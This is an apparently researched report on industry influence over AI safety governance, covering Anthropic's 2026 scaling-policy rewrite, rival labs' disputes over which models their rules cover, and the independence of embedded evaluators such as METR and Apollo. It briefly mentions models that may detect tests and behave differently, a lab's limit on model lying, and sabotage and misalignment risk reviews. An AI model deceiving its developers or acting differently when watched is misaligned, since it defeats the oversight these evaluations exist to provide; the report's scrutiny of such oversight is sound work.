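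Company papers increasingly dealt with alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and with testing models, mostly before release. Academics came to do most of the research on bias. Only 4% of company papers covered high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. Strauss and colleagues suspect commercial motives, since documenting a product's harms could hurt its sales or invite regulation.

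However, the corresponding figure for universities was only 6%. If commercial motives were the main cause, universities should have done much better, because they don't sell chatbots. Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation that accounts for the academic neglect more easily, which is that outsiders can't study how people use the models because companies keep the records to themselves. Withholding data is also a form of influence, but it calls for different remedies, such as a legal right of access for researchers.

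About 15% of the companies' papers in the sample concerned safety or reliability, compared with about 12% of the universities' papers, so companies do not appear to neglect safety research in general. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the universities, so their choice of topics may well set the agenda for other researchers. The emphasis on testing fits Yew and Judge's account, but it may also arise because companies that have promised to test their models need research on how to do it.

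Research on social media measures industry influence more directly. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the studies in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, such as past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Undisclosed ties were also common among reviewers and editors. Studies with industry ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features, and they got more attention from policymakers and the press.

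This goes further than Abdalla and Abdalla's count of professors' company ties. It still doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's choices, because companies may prefer to work with researchers whose interests already suit them. An equivalent study of AI governance would check whether researchers with ties to frontier labs propose weaker rules than those without.

Such a study would need better disclosure. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note that most scientists know to report payments and shares, but that they vary in whether they report past grants, collaborations and special access to data. They want journals to consider auditing old papers for undisclosed interests. They also accept that working with companies gives academics data they could not get otherwise.

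### The evidence that companies send to regulators

When an American agency considers a new rule, it usually invites written comments from the public. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI, and used language models to extract and help classify the sources that each comment cited.

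The comments showed the opposite of what one theory of *information capture* describes, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. The first two columns below compare citation counts with those in business comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own |
|---|---|---|---|
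| Business | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2% |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 16% |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 14% |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 40% |

Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms assert their positions while their associations supply the legal case. They had expected businesses to cite themselves unusually often, because earlier research had found this among food companies. Instead, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

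Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. They also see a conflict between industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence businesses cite. That criticism holds only if the same firms do both, which the study did not check. Its "business" category covers every company that commented, from frontier labs to firms that merely use AI, so the results don't show how Anthropic or OpenAI in particular behaves. A company can also provide useful facts about its own products without citing anything. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about private meetings and agenda-setting, which don't appear in public comments.

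Research on other American regulations comes closer to measuring results, though its findings conflict. Tran and colleagues describe work by Susan Webb Yackee and others finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and rejected them. Tran and colleagues could not run a similar test for AI because many proposals in their sample had not led to regulation.

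## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards were not ready. Gallagher calls the old policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier lab had made. In 2024 Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard such commitments once they became inconvenient.

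### What version 3 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the commitment before any situation had required it to pause.

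The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause | No promise to pause, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Current (ASL-3) protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept |
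| Security against state-backed theft of model weights | Required at a later level | Recommended for the industry |
| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has made the risks acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Published safety goals | None required | A Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Assessment of overall risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

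Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the speed of AI progress) in two cases. The first is when it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is the case its critics worry about most.

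The Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments. The Risk Reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

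Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release. In February, Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review.

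### How the promise had already loosened

The 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its limits only in an extreme emergency. Version 2, in October 2024, had a much wider escape clause, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards because doing so would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This made the promise to pause depend on what competitors did. Yet the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

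Other parts of the 2023 policy had gone by then as well:

- In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A model that reached that point would only prompt more tests.
- The same version dropped the sixfold safety margin between tests and danger, because the science could not support a precise figure.
- In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level of tests before building models at the current one. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards two months later, so this promise was about to come due.
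- In May 2025, the month it activated them, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing one.

Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had broken some of its own rules. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold margin. The new version of the rules lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the margin, so two of these breaches would no longer be breaches.

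Some of these changes were sensible, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones and the margin had always been a guess. METR predicted in 2023 that the policies would improve with practice. Anthropic's policy did become more workable with practice, but mostly because it required less of the company.

Version 2's escape clause allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards only if another company had reached the threshold or was about to. Under version 3, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic can be the first to cross it.

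### Anthropic's verdict on its own theory

When it published version 3, Anthropic listed four things it had hoped the original policy would do, and reported on each:

- The policy would make the company treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Anthropic says this worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard it built increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost.
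- Other companies would copy it. Anthropic says this also worked. Besides the similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some companies added filters for biological weapons, and the laws in California, New York and Europe drew on the same principles.
- Crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. This mostly failed, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one.
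- By the time models needed safeguards too demanding for one company, governments would be ready to coordinate them. This failed too. Anthropic wrote that federal discussion of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction.

Biology shows why the thresholds were hard to use. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that they are clearly safe. But passing a written test does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

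Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

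The two successes came where Anthropic could act alone, or others could copy it, at little expense. This roughly fits Hermle and Leicht's theory, since they expected companies to keep safeguards that do not threaten the business.

Anthropic's account of the politics is also open to challenge. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, objected that the company treats political will as outside its control, although its chief executive has spent years telling the public that a pause is neither possible nor desirable. In 2024, Anthropic also asked California not to enforce the contents of safety protocols before a disaster. Anthropic took part in the politics it describes, though one company's lobbying does not explain the whole federal climate.

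### The pressure to declare a model harmless

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Gallagher quotes him as saying the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and finding that one had could have forced a ruinous slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

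On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later version 3 removed that threshold. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that staff had been discussing something similar since January 2025, so the rewrite was not a sudden reaction to one model.

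Karnofsky's diagnosis is persuasive, but it supports two different remedies. Anthropic could make less depend on its own judgment of whether a model is dangerous, so that it has no reason to shade that judgment, or it could let someone else judge. It chose the first. The Risk Reports may well be more candid as a result, but Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop if it reports that a model is dangerous.

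Chris Painter of METR, the group that first proposed such policies, liked the new emphasis on transparency. But he worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

### GovAI's analysis

Williams and Freund gave the new policy its most careful outside assessment. They raised six concerns:

- Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.
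- Anthropic let people believe that the promise was binding and did not correct them, so they have less reason to trust its new ones.
- Companies that modelled their frameworks on the RSP may weaken them without becoming more transparent in return.
- Anthropic is campaigning for regulation less than its own argument requires.
- It could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before it releases its most capable models.
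- It still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

They were less troubled than others by the loss of the promise itself. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the escape clause meant it never had to.

Williams and Freund based their favourable conclusion on a comparison of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They preferred the last option because they considered honesty about constraints better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". No existing protection became weaker, and they also welcomed the reporting on internal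 models, the detailed goals in the Roadmap, and a promise to try to match any competitor's better safeguard at similar cost.

This looks realistic as a forecast of what Anthropic would do. Oliver Habryka, one of the company's harshest critics, agreed that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. So GovAI's verdict can be explained without its closeness to the labs.

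Williams and Freund accommodate Anthropic through the options they consider. In all three, Anthropic alone decides what to do with the promise, and no outside body judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Although their first concern is that a pause could have prompted governments to act, they count only its drawbacks when they compare the options. Almost any withdrawal that a company announces openly would also meet their main standard, that an honest withdrawal is better than a promise nobody will keep. Habryka started from the same judgement about the old policy and concluded that Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause.

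### What people had relied on

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change before breaking its promise, but complained that the company had benefited from it for more than two years. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, who helped draft the policy, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

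Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had used these commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to adopt strict ones. The last claim matters most here because it amounts to a charge that scaling policies displaced regulation.

In his reply, Thomas conceded that many statements by Anthropic and its staff in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and said this deserved criticism. But he thought the policy was meant to make regulation more likely by showing governments that if-then commitments worked. He said it failed at this because political will faded, other companies adopted too little of it, and precise thresholds set years in advance worked badly. He regarded this last finding as a partial success, since a voluntary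 trial had exposed a bad rule before anyone made it law.

Thomas then asked how the company's language had damaged the prospects for regulation. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, nobody names an official who held back because of the RSP, so the charge that the policy displaced stricter laws is still mostly inference. There is good evidence, including an employee's admission, that the policy misled people who trusted it.

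Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's experiment in self-restraint was over and that only "statements of intent" remained. He said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice to pause for an extended period.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Anthropic changed its rule in public. In three cases that Gallagher describes, other labs kept their rules and argued that they did not apply.

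Google promises in its framework to run new safety tests whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, the watchdog Gallagher writes for, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also run further tests, which in its view showed that the release was safe.

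Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along, and that for seven days the public used a frontier model while Google pointed to tests of the previous one. The inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. If Google's second answer was true, Google had tested the model, and its fault was failing to publish the results or identify the model.

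In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI maintained that its safeguards against misalignment were not meant for that model. Its safety report was inconsistent. In the introduction, the company said it was activating the safeguards that went with the model's cybersecurity rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

xAI had the clearest rule, its 50% limit on lying, but it exempted the model that scored 71.9% because that model was built for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models do. By her account xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just within the limit.

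None of the three companies admitted a breach, and all of them argued about which models a rule covered. A precise number did not prevent this dispute in xAI's case, because the company could still decide what the number applied to. No one outside the companies had the authority to settle the question before release.

These releases all came before Anthropic published version 3, so they cannot be the imitation that Williams and Freund feared. They give some support to Anthropic's complaint that its competitors were not matching its promises, and they show that its example had not been enough to make other labs keep their own. Gallagher thinks the old RSP failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to Anthropic's explanation. But she draws the opposite lesson, that someone other than the companies should write the standards.

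### Later revisions and the delay of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought that was right. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment required it. This wording favors pausing more than the February text did, but it does not bind the company.

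Other revisions changed who could check the company's work. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. This partly answers the complaint that the triggers for review were too narrow. Version 3.4, however, reduced access within the company. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says it needs to protect very sensitive information as it grows. But it had also relied on its staff to object if the public version of a report was misleading, and fewer employees can now tell whether it is.

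The threshold for automated research changed twice. Under the July definition, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects two years of AI progress in one year and automation is a plausible cause. If training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year (three times the computing power and three times the efficiency), it would have to become about 81 times more effective (nine times nine) in that year.

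The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that in August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones.

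Anthropic's old policy had pushed it to deny dangerous capabilities, but the company had now declared one early, based on a forecast. This fits Karnofsky's account well, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks. The declaration also shows what Anthropic gave up, since the new policy calls for a pause at this threshold only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds. The policy does call for ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of AI development inside the company, and Risk Reports with outside review.

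Anthropic has so far done well by its own measures. By April it had launched the security projects in its first Roadmap. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This is some evidence that public goals can motivate safety work without a threat to pause development, though the company chose goals it thought achievable.

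Anthropic then slowed down, though no rule required it to. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, Dario Amodei revealed that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones.

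This counts against the strongest form of Hermle and Leicht's theory, in which investors would never tolerate such a delay. It also surprised Mowshowitz (2026), who a month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the share filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is short for the "extended" pause that Mowshowitz had said would prove him wrong.

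In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He hoped to formalize the new practices over time. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, still in force when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December, requires neither the delay nor the 14-day wait.

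## The independence of evaluators and governance institutes, 2023–2026

Anthropic grades its own progress under its scaling policy, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have each decided which models their own rules cover. Outsiders can check these judgements only if the company gives them access. Between 2023 and late 2026, outside evaluators went from briefly testing nearly finished models to working at desks inside Anthropic's offices. They have used their access to publish some unwelcome findings, but the companies still choose the evaluators and control much of what the public can read.

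### From testing finished models to working inside the labs

Britain founded the first public AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, so companies took part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

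Nonprofit evaluators also worked by invitation. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the terms varied. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini in 2025. For GPT-5, METR could read the model's full reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed its report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the published version left out, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions.

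METR then began to review the companies' arguments as well as their models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the unredacted draft of the report and asked Anthropic for further evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

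Tests before a release could still be limited. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through remote access and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the model's fit with the existing trend and partly on a little extra information from Anthropic.

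Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, went further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that outside evaluators need to work inside the company. A model can do damage long before release, while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may detect a test and behave differently. Apollo cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident arose too early in development for any test of the final version to have caught it.

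### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged the same access to OpenAI on 12 September.

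Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, set out what such arrangements should include in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 people have signed. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and described them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

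| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | The Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Several organisations with different expertise |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Less than employee-level, in Mowshowitz's judgement | Evaluators disclose what access they had |
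| Scope | Risk assessments; Amodei's pledge also covered incidents, training and safety commitments | Agreed with each assessor | Models, serious incidents, training, deployment and safeguards |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say whether the redactions mattered | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Evaluators keep full editorial control |
| Delay or veto | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay | Robust protection against company interference |
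| Publication | METR publishes its results | Assessors publish independently | Evaluators are open about methods, findings and terms |

METR's freedom from a veto was new. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was written under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But a company that can suppress a report may influence it without using that power, because the evaluator has a reason to be careful about what it writes.

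Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had voluntarily chosen four credible partners. He also concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, and that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from it. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, which companies made in the White House Accord, to work with independent evaluators or auditors. OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to meeting the Forum's condition about using several organisations, but Anthropic has given one organisation deeper access.

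Accenture, Anthropic's other main evaluator, appears to break the Forum's first condition, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm would test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. The lack of other funding explains why Anthropic pays its evaluator, but not why it chose one of its biggest customers.

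Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce is now also one of OpenAI's four assessors. Professional bodies often write standards for their own members, but someone else should judge whether the members meet them.

### What the redactions removed

METR's access produced a useful result within three weeks of the October announcement. In its public August report, Anthropic had said that its research was sped up by less than a factor of two, the level in its early-warning threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted text, where it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that it was plausible the true figure was higher.

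In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. The timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind, but without access to the private report, nobody outside the company could have known that the public version sounded more confident.

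The same day, METR published a second, broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opened by reporting that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) had described Anthropic's right to redact as covering certain sensitive findings, but for this study it covered any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

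Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the full report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic has a serious reason for keeping the material from the public. An account of what speeds up AI research could help rivals speed up theirs, which would also worsen the problem METR was studying. But that is a much weaker reason to refuse legislators a confidential reading, and White did not offer one.

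The redactions also make it harder to judge METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but was giving her own views, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much evidence as possible. She wrote that scientists should not have to trust that evaluators "are making the right judgment calls". If evaluators publish only a verdict, companies can more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

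### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it signed with METR, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

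Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how. An outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to settle the matter.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever side is right. Anthropic lists speaking directly to employees as one of the main advantages of embedded evaluators. Employees who have seen three colleagues dismissed after a dispute involving METR may tell an evaluator less. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Evaluators therefore need to be independent, and employees also need to know in advance what they can tell an evaluator without risking their jobs.

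### Who chooses the questions

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Outside evaluators can take over the grading but may still have limited say over what to examine. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended because each team uses its own methods to assess a particular capability, but that description doesn't specify who picks the capability.

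METR's report on GPT-5 covered catastrophic risks from a model acting autonomously. It left out misuse, persuasion, weapons and whether the model was aligned. METR specialises in autonomy, so these omissions don't suggest that OpenAI kept it away from the other subjects. But people who hear only that METR tested GPT-5 may think the test covered more than it did. OpenAI's November agreements also define what each assessor will study. Labs and assessors have to agree on some terms, and publishing them, as the Forum recommends, would at least show what nobody examined.

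Evaluators disagree about where an evaluation should start. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims, much as auditors do in other industries. Cotra thinks most of these claims are too vague to test, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thinks evaluators should instead form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do.

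Apollo's method gives a company less room to explain away a bad result, because the company has already said what it believes. But the method also lets the company influence the agenda by choosing what to claim. Cotra's method avoids this, though it requires broad access and the freedom to publish evidence. Anthropic's redactions limited that freedom in November.

Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. METR can publish a critical report but cannot stop a release. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. He is right about authority, and this is the weak point in Amodei's comparison with banks, which cannot dismiss their supervisors. Gyges also thinks the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but METR's November reviews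 are evidence against that, since they revealed something Anthropic had left out of its public report.

### Money and careers

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is the best-known attempt to trace the evaluators' ties. Bak-Coleman, who had earlier studied industry influence on social media research, mapped the links between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and the Forum's twelve member organisations. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities, which help set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He cites a paper from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy for his claim that many of these organisations grew with effective altruist money, but he allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

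One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. The field is certainly small, but in 2025 Hedley organised an open letter urging state officials to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, so his apparent conflict of interest did not make him protective of his former employer.

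METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses a lot of free computing from the labs in the form of access to their models. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funders, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR's rules therefore allow money from people who have profited from the companies. It also has public funders, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

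Apollo, by contrast, charges companies a market rate for evaluating them. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), payment cannot depend on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. This makes its relationship with them easy to see, but Apollo still has a reason to want repeat business, much as METR has a reason to want repeat access.

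The UN's AI panel has faced the same suspicion. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the panel had assessed. The UN's admission shows that the conflicts were real, but to show that they affected the panel's work, a critic would have to point to something the panel left out or softened.

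People also move between these institutions and into government. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy, ran Open Philanthropy before joining the company in 2025. Cotra also worked at Open Philanthropy before joining METR. Michael Chen, a former METR employee, now advises California's emergency services office, according to his MATS profile. That office receives the incident reports required by SB 53, so it needs people who understand frontier models, and nearly all of them have worked with the labs.

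Joint papers are a more open kind of tie. Goemans and colleagues, nine from Google DeepMind and two from GovAI, list every affiliation on the first page. They recommend more monitoring after release and more attention to the companies themselves, both of which could burden Google. But they also argue that tests before release are becoming less reliable, which could help a company that opposes making release depend on such tests. Jonas Freund, one of the two from GovAI, co-wrote that year's critical assessment of Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic competes with Google, so a critic who claims that a researcher is protecting a lab would have to specify which one.

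### Replies to the charge

The organisations mainly answer that they disclose and manage conflicts of interest. Under its policy, METR asks staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. It has reported, for instance, that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges praises this candour but argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have had to step aside.

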